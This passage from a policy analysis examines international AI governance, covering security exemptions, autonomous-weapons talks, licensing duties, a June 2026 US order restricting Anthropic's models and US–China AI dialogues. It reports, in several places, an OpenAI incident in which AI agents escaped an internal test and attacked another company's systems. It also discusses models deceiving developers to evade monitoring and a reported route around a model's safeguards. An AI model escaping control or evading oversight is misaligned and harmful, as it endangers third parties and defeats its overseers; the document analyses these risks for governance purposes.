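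| Link to those interests | One version required the activities to be "necessary" | The activities need only be "related to" protecting them |
| Compliance with international law | Three versions made it a condition, with the word "if" | An "understanding" |
| Who decides | One version left it to the state to determine what was necessary | Not specified |

The change from "if" to "with the understanding" probably matters most. Under the earlier wording, an intelligence service that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption, and the AI treaty would have applied to it. The final wording allows its government to argue that the exemption still applies, even though the service would still be breaking human rights law.

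The final text dropped the version that let each government judge for itself what its security required, as well as a phrase that expressly covered foreign intelligence. The draft does not record which governments proposed which version, so it can't show whether the strongest military powers wanted the loosest wording. Every version contained some exemption, and by December 2023 the negotiators were arguing about how wide to make it.

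The EU's history is similar. The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments added defence and national security to the exclusion in their December 2022 negotiating position. They had a legal argument, since the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, though that treaty was already in force when the Commission drafted its narrower exclusion.

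Governments also had a recent reason to want an explicit exemption. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases about phone and internet data, that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure outside EU law. Governments could therefore no longer rely on the founding treaty alone to keep their agencies outside the AI Act. The division of powers gave them a respectable argument for the exemption, and they pressed it because they wanted to keep control of their agencies.

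#### Existing humanitarian law

The AI Act's preamble also argues that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating the use of lethal force. This is reasonable for an army choosing targets in a war, because humanitarian law already requires it to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. But humanitarian law has almost no rules for an intelligence service reading messages in peacetime or a defence laboratory training a model, so the exemption leaves a gap in AI-specific rules for those activities.

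### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons provides a test of the legal explanations, because none of them is an obstacle there. The convention, which has 128 parties, exists to regulate weapons, so governments cannot object that military AI is outside its scope. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years. If governments had exempted their armies elsewhere only because they were waiting for the proper forum, they should have been willing to negotiate in this one.

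JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The opponents included some of the largest military powers. An AFP report published by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), names the United States, Russia and Israel.

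The conference in Geneva decided everything by consensus, so any party could block a decision. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank in the final days. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said about closed meetings, but the sequence of texts is specific:

1. A clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
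2. By Thursday evening the main verbs and nouns were all in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing humanitarian law.
4. During the night the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
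5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Under the decision that followed, a group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only then will the parties decide whether it will be binding, and any of them can block it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

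Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August. A government that sincerely believed this would give up little by writing that law down, yet the Friday text, which was devoted mainly to doing so, did not win agreement. One innocent explanation is that codifying a general rule means deciding what it requires in particular cases, and some governments might expect to lose that argument. Another is that Russia's chief delegate reportedly lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But the two governments resisted even in a forum with clear authority over weapons, which makes it hard to believe that legal technicalities explain their position elsewhere.

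The decision also counts against the broadest version of Proposition 2. Nearly 100 governments were prepared to consider binding limits on weapons that their own armies might use. Many of them have no prospect of leading in such weapons and would benefit from limits on the states that do, so they had less to give up than Russia. The evidence fits a narrower proposition, that the states with the most military capability to lose resist binding rules on it. A cap on frontier training would most need the agreement of those same states. However, a rule on autonomous weapons would restrict how armies use AI without preventing anyone from building a more capable model.

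### State laboratories and loss of control

Exempting the state does limited damage to a rule against terrorist misuse, because the rule still covers the private groups it targets. Resolution 1540 works similarly, without restricting states' own arsenals. The main risks are theft from an exempt laboratory and covert state hackers.

When developers lose control of an AI system, the danger comes from the system itself. If a model escapes from a defence laboratory and damages a hospital network abroad, the harm is the same as if it had escaped from a company. A national security exemption therefore excludes some of the accidents the rule is meant to prevent.

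Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of a serious accident, and a safety rule cuts that chance to 0.1%. If the rule covers all ten, the combined risk falls from about 10% to about 1%. If two of them are exempt defence laboratories, the combined risk is about 2.8%, and those two account for more than 70% of it. Governments might also move dangerous work into exempt laboratories to escape the rule. If they moved two more projects, the risk would rise to about 4.6%. Under wording like the EU's, they would not need to build new laboratories, because a company working exclusively on a military system shares the exemption.

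OpenAI's accident of July 2026 shows how the European treaty's exemptions would apply. The research exemption might have excluded the company's internal test of a research model from the treaty, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover testing that lets agents break into another company's systems, because such testing has the potential to interfere with people's rights. That argument would fail if a defence ministry had run the same test for military purposes, because the defence exemption has no exception for dangerous testing.

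An exempt laboratory may still be careful. Its government has strong reasons to prevent accidents that would hurt its own country first, and armed forces often have strict internal safety rules. The state may also be responsible under general international law for harm it causes abroad, but that responsibility mostly matters after the damage is done. Other countries can't check safety rules they aren't allowed to read, and a government racing a rival may accept risks to foreigners who had no say in the decision.

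Governments have accepted at least one rule on accidents that covers military sites. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires states to warn others of a radioactive release that could cross borders and affect their safety, and it applies to reactors "wherever located", including those on naval vessels. Notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar duty for AI would require a defence laboratory to report that a model had escaped, but not to explain how the model was built. This would help only if the laboratory noticed the escape in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

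## Loss-of-control limits written as duties to regulate private developers

Companies build most frontier models, so a treaty could exempt defence laboratories and still cover most of the work that might lead to loss of control. Negotiators could model such a treaty on Resolution 1540. Each state would promise to license the developers on its territory, test their models and stop any project that failed the tests. National officials would carry out these duties under national law, and no foreign inspector would need to enter a laboratory. Like a misuse rule, the treaty would require governments to control private parties, but it would have the same purpose as a limit on frontier development.

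### Existing duties to prevent harm abroad

States are already responsible for some of the harm that private companies cause across borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set rules for the smelter's future operation.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, apply two duties of this kind to AI:

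- **The Corfu Channel principle** forbids a state to knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. It takes its name from a 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The principle also covers what a state should have known.
- **The no-harm principle** requires a state to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other countries, even from lawful activities. A low probability of disaster is enough to trigger the duty.

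Both require *due diligence*, which means reasonable effort given the state's capacity, not a guarantee of success. The no-harm principle suits loss of control better, because a company may lose control of a model without breaking the law or intending harm. The principle also obliges governments to keep up with technology. Since July 2026, a government that hosts a frontier laboratory could hardly claim not to know that AI agents can break out of a test and attack other people's computers.

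These duties are much weaker before an accident than after one. On Coco and Dias's reading, a state breaches either duty only once harm has happened, and breaches the no-harm principle only if it then fails to compensate the victims. That works for a damaged orchard or a hacked company, but it would be useless against the permanent loss of control that worries supporters of a cap.

It is also unclear how far the duties cover digital harm. The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the UN's International Law Commission, state that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". They would require a government to authorise hazardous activities in advance, which is close to licensing. But they cover only physical activities with physical effects, and governments have never turned them into a treaty. Costa Rica holds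 that the no-harm duty extends to non-physical harm, including harm done through computer networks. Other governments still dispute whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all.

Courts can make the due diligence standard stricter. According to the University of Auckland, the International Court of Justice held in its 2025 climate opinion that states owe "stringent" due diligence in limiting climate change. The court had decades of largely agreed science to draw on, but there is no comparable agreement on what a careful government would require of an AI laboratory.

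*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It starts from the right to life, which human rights bodies interpret as requiring governments to guard against foreseeable threats as well as not to kill. The threat need not be imminent. In one case, the UN Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The paper also relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against grave harm.

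Their argument goes further than the cases behind it. The European court was dealing with well-understood hazards, such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, whereas Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so for China the argument has to rest on customary law. The article also does not specify what the regulations should contain, so a treaty would still have to settle the most contested points, such as which models need a licence and what a developer must show to get one.

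### The Outer Space Treaty's rule for private companies

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is the closest existing model for a licensing duty. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised by letting companies operate under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of their government. The state is also internationally responsible for what these companies do, as it is for its own space agency. A later convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault.

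Governments carry out this duty through domestic licensing. An American satellite company needs one licence to launch and another to use radio frequencies, but no international inspector visits its factory. Companies can sometimes evade licensing by going abroad. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to authorise four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them the next month on an Indian rocket and later paid a $900,000 penalty. An AI developer that failed to get a licence at home could similarly rent computing power in another country, so the treaty would have to cover a state's companies abroad as well as those on its territory.

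Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers government agencies and private companies alike, which is its most useful feature for AI. Under a similar rule for AI, a state could not escape responsibility by moving a project from a company to a ministry. But states accepted Article VI when private spaceflight barely existed, so they gave up little, whereas AI companies are already rich and politically influential. Article VI also does not limit how powerful a rocket may be. States agreed only to take responsibility for private companies, which is a weaker promise than agreeing to stop them.

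### Certification and the loss of trade

A treaty that leaves enforcement to governments needs a way to deal with governments that don't enforce it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and judge whether each state had adopted them in law and could enforce them. The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering efforts.

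Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a certified state would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware beforehand. Companies that train large models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Governments could choose how to implement the standards, which the paper says would "preserve national sovereignty". Companies would deal with domestic regulators, so they would not have to show their methods to foreign officials.

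A state that failed certification would lose trade in several steps:

1. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from the uncertified state.
2. They could also stop selling it advanced chips and other inputs for AI.
3. In a stricter version, states would have to write these bans into their own laws to be certified themselves, so a government that went on trading would risk its own certificate.

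The import ban would also affect companies outside the AI industry. A carmaker that had designed parts with an uncertified model could lose its foreign customers, which would give it a strong reason to lobby its own government for certification. But customs officers cannot tell which model was used to design a car, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

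The precedents suggest that trade pressure works best on smaller countries. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rated the United States non-compliant on disclosing who owns companies. It did not put the United States on either of its lists of weak jurisdictions, though it has listed many smaller states. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key market left the stricter version of their scheme, others might follow until the scheme collapsed. The United States and China are the most likely to leave, and a limit on frontier AI needs both countries.

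Aviation is a more encouraging case because foreign governments corrected a national regulator that had been too lenient with a domestic manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other regulators largely relied on the agency's judgement. After a second fatal crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and the European Union one day before. Foreign governments could act by closing their airspace because the aircraft had to enter their territory to do harm or earn money. But an AI laboratory can lose control of a model it has never sold to anyone, as OpenAI did, so a ban on the finished product might come too late.

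### Loss-of-control duties in domestic law

Some governments have already imposed such duties on their own developers. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in September 2024, as Druzin and colleagues recount, but the state passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. The Act's duties are binding, but signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

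| | EU code of practice, with the AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | Close to California's |
| **Treatment of loss of control** | One of four risks that developers must always assess | A catastrophic risk if a model that evades control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Close to California's |
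| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Power to stop a model** | The European Commission can demand its withdrawal from the market | None | None |
| **In effect** | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |

The EU addresses loss of control most directly. Its code describes people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists warning signs such as deception and self-replication. Developers that sign the code promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. California covers internal use better, because it requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight.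 EU rules apply mainly to models that companies intend to put on the market.

These laws might not cover an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. That provision might apply, but a company could dispute it. In Europe, a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a research model it never planned to release.

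The two American states also dropped the provisions closest to a limit. California's vetoed bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release, but the version agreed with the governor left it out. Foreign inspectors and international bodies had no part in either decision, so concerns about sovereignty cannot explain them. Legislators and governors worried about growth and competitiveness, and would have the same worries about a treaty.

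In Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill would go much further than any of these laws by banning systems that surpass human cognition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that is closer to licensing. Before releasing an advanced model, developers would have to put it through a federal programme that tests for signs of loss of control. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

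China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. These checks mostly cover content, and the rules exempt research that a company keeps to itself. Still, a duty to limit loss-of-control risks would require China to change what its regulators test more than whether companies need permission.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

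In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can restrict access to a developer's models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards to block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 was the more capable version. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department suspending all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. By midnight it had switched both models off for everyone, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

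The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a working cyber weapon available, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

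The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). But in mid-July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) said that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

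This is strong evidence that a government can take a closed model away from the public. One letter was enough because the company controlled access through its own servers. It is weaker evidence that a government could enforce a limit on development. The order addressed misuse, and it restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training a better one. It would have done little about an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a few weeks later. A letter also could not recall an open-weight model. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Closed models are a partial exception, because the company can cut off access.

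The legal basis was uncertain too. The letter relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House of Representatives in January, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A treaty duty to stop dangerous projects would therefore need a clear law behind it, or a developer might defeat it in court.

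The order also shows how a government could misuse a licensing power. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism, neither of which the June order included.

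### Where a duty to regulate companies fails

#### State projects and military contracts

A rule about private developers does not cover state-run laboratories. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argue that the most serious risks will appear first in the private sector and that agreement on military AI will take longer. Excluding state projects was a sensible starting point in 2023, but it leaves the same loophole as the national security exemptions in other AI rules, because a government could move dangerous work into an exempt project.

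A state could use a defence contract to put a company's most dangerous work under military rules, without taking over the company or ending its civilian licence. California's law already makes a related exception by leaving the lawful activity of the federal government out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Other countries might not be able to tell whether any rules applied to the exempt work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey partly because governments often regulate AI in these areas through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether rules exist.

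#### Licensed laboratories

If negotiators copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, a government could argue that licensing a laboratory exempts it from the rule. This reading is probably wrong, because a licence gives permission without making the holder an agent of the state. But the argument is stronger if the government also funds the laboratory, sets its goals or places officials inside it, and the most important laboratories are the most likely to have such ties. Negotiators could avoid this by naming developers directly and, as the Outer Space Treaty does, covering government agencies as well.

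#### National champions

The most serious weakness is that the regulator may want the company to win. A government in a race could grant every licence its leading developer asked for and still cite its licensing law, testing office and paperwork as evidence of reasonable effort under a due diligence standard. A rival government would see only the outcome, and might suspect favouritism even if the regulator was honest. The June order will not reassure such a rival, because a government that can switch off one company's model within hours can just as easily choose not to act against another's.

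Specific duties would leave less room for this. Compliance is easier to judge when a rule requires every developer to report an escaped model within 72 hours than when it requires developers to be safe. Other governments would still need some way to check that the duty was enforced, and the strongest checks involve the intrusion that this kind of treaty is meant to avoid.

#### Tests that nobody knows how to set

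Licensing to prevent loss of control also assumes that a regulator can recognise a safe model. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make an advanced AI reliably share human values. A model might pass every available test and still behave differently once it became more capable or was no longer observed.

This objection is strong against a licence that certifies a superhuman system as safe, but much weaker against rules on containment and monitoring, which do not depend on solving that problem. In July, a regulator would not have needed to know why the agents behaved as they did to require OpenAI to stop a test after finding unexplained network traffic.

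### What happens to the sovereignty cost

A duty to regulate private developers would largely let a state keep its secrets and refuse inspectors, because an international body would review laws and results rather than code. This would meaningfully reduce the loss of sovereignty for countries that worry mainly about foreign inspectors or espionage.

Whether a state keeps the power to decide what its developers may train depends on who sets the conditions for a licence. Trager and colleagues would require a licence at about the level where Scher and colleagues would ban training. If the treaty barred governments from issuing such a licence until an international body agreed, the two designs would restrict the state almost equally. A minister could tell voters that the country had only agreed to regulate its companies, but it would also have given up building a more capable model through them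 without that body's agreement.

If each government set its own conditions, it would give up little sovereignty, but the treaty would not limit anything a government wanted to build. A treaty between these two versions would set common minimum duties on containment, monitoring, incident reporting and the ability to shut a model down. Governments have reasons to want these duties at home whatever their rivals do, since an escaped model is likely to harm its own country first. The EU, California and New York have already adopted some of them without a treaty. Under this version, governments would give up less sovereignty to make frontier development safer.

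If a cap on frontier development were written as a duty for each state to regulate its own companies, there would be no outside inspectors to confirm that a rival was holding its companies back.

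## The US–China AI talks as a test of the claim

Any serious limit on frontier development would need both the United States and China, and in 2026 the two governments discussed AI directly. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Officials had last held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024, which led later that year to the agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the 2026 talks for the United States, and much of what the public knows about them comes from his interviews.

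The claim predicts that misuse by private actors will come up first in such talks and get furthest, perhaps as far as a written text that imposes duties. It also predicts that both governments will avoid limits on their own development, especially limits that need inspectors, and that their officials will justify this by citing the rival's position or their own state's authority. A misuse agreement that stalled although both governments wanted it would count against the claim, as would a promise by either state to restrain its own use of AI.

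### Beijing, May: the protocol on non-state actors

On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol. Reuters reported that it would contain best practices for keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's model Mythos had just exposed major flaws in software, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system.

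The Chinese government confirmed much less. According to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, its foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". His remark suggests a broader agenda than misuse by terrorists and criminals.

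The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the official American summary of the summit, covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. This is surprising because Bessent had called the planned talks on AI protocols one of the summit's three most important achievements.

No text of the protocol appears to have been made public by early December, nearly seven months after Bessent's interview. Neither the AI passages in the two governments' September statements nor the Chinese accounts of the November meeting mention one. An unpublished version may exist, or Bessent may have been describing something he hoped to negotiate. By comparison, Resolution 1540 went from President Bush's proposal to a binding text in seven months.

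One possible reason is that the two sides disagreed about who should write it. In the same interview, Bessent said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He wanted to build in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". On the same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks for risk assessment or compliance that the United States had defined alone. Cai does not speak for the government, but the objection is about sovereignty and applies as much to a misuse rule as to a cap.

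### Washington, September: a channel for incidents

By September the heads of several leading American AI companies were calling for stricter regulation of frontier development, but both governments opposed slowing it down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Each side therefore saw restraint as a way for the other to gain, which is a very direct example of the concern about relative gains.

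Bessent was still willing to discuss what he called "shared risks". He told Axios he expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On 20 September, he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

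China's commerce ministry did not mention the proposal when it described the meeting four days later. It said only that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). But that same day Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". This was the clearest Chinese support for the aim of the May protocol, though Xi did not limit his remark to misuse by non-state actors.

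After the summit, both governments published short statements with nearly the same content. The White House's September fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the superhuman systems that the term usually means. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement did not use it. The difference matters little for a dialogue, but a treaty would need both governments to agree on what they were regulating.

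Berkowitz also notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July, for example, attacked another American company, and Washington might not consider that China's business. A government that stayed quiet about an incident would not clearly be breaking a promise, and the other government would probably learn of it only from the press or its own spies.

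Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*, as the summit closed, that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House fact sheet, published a few hours later, reported a dialogue and an undefined channel, but these do not change that judgement much.

### Shenzhen, November: humans in military decisions

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both subjects concern how each country runs its own AI systems, so the agenda had moved well beyond private misuse.

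Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow a commander to launch an attack and leave drones to choose their own targets, which the first might forbid.

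The Chinese accounts do not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. Xi's words could include military decisions, so they are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the summit.

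BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua report uses that phrase, and BigGo Finance gives no details of the guardrails.

The accounts of the three meetings compare as follows:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors; the White House fact sheet has nothing on AI | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI, with no subject given |
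| **Washington, September** | A dialogue and a channel for "SI" incidents | A dialogue and a channel for "AI" incidents |
| **Shenzhen, November** | Bessent reported agreement on human involvement in major military decisions | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

Only the September commitments appear in official statements from both governments. Reports of the protocol and the agreement on military decisions come mainly from Bessent's television interviews, so they are much weaker evidence of what China accepted.

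### Caps, inspections and chips

None of these accounts mentions inspections of data centres or a cap on training, even as a rejected proposal. This fits proposition 2 but supports it less strongly than a refusal would, because neither government appears to have proposed a limit.

The American explanations do fit the claim. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Proposition 1 treats misuse as a threat that brings rivals together, but Bessent used it as a reason to stay ahead of China.

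Chinese officials objected more to the prospect of the United States controlling the rules. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that after the September summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue continuing alongside it. When a reporter asked on 16 November about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Neither spokesperson objected to inspectors, since nobody had suggested a rule that needed any.

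Greer said in September that the talks also excluded American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, with new restrictions that included chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule started on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

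Chip controls are the nearest thing to a development limit between the two countries, because they restrict the computing power that Chinese developers can use for training. But the United States imposes them unilaterally and accepts no similar limit itself, as one would expect from a government concerned about relative gains. These one-sided controls also give China reason to suspect that an American proposal for a mutual cap would be another way to hold it back.

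### Stated principles and verified constraints

In Bessent's account, the talks addressed private misuse first, which broadly matches the claim. But the later commitments concern the states' own conduct. The incident channel could require a government to report failures in its own country's laboratories, and the agreement on military decisions would restrain its armed forces. According to Proposition 2, governments resist such rules, yet the incident channel is better documented than the misuse protocol.

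None of these commitments includes any compliance checking. This suggests dividing rules by their form as well as their subject. A *stated principle* is a commitment that a government announces without giving others an agreed way to check it. A *verified constraint* rules out something that the government might want to do and lets others find out whether it has done it anyway. The US–China record contains only stated principles:

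| Subject | Stated principle | Verified constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by private actors** | The May protocol, as Bessent described it; Xi's September remark on misuse | None |
| **The state's own conduct** | Human control over nuclear weapons (2024); the incident channel; human involvement in major military decisions | None |

A promise to involve humans in military decisions is easy to make partly because it would be so hard to check. Inspectors would need to know whether an officer had really considered an attack or just approved whatever the software recommended. To find out, they would have to examine command systems, records of operations and perhaps the software itself, which neither country would readily show the other. Either government can therefore make the promise without giving up any secrets, and can interpret "involved" as it likes.

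Such promises can still be useful. Military officials who already oppose autonomous attacks can cite them in internal arguments, and later negotiators can make them more specific. Sun Chenghao suggested in May that the two countries build on their nuclear statement with detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so even this proposal would leave both countries considerable freedom.

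On the night after Bessent's interview, the American government was resisting a mandate in Geneva to negotiate binding limits on autonomous weapons. It was willing to announce a principle about human control but not to start negotiating a law on a closely related subject. The Geneva dispute was about legal obligation, and the parties had not yet reached the question of inspections, so governments may resist binding rules as well as verified ones.

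What a rule covers still matters, because a cap on training needs much more verification than a misuse rule to be worth signing, and governments probably resist verification most.

#### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a wider agreement on human control. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

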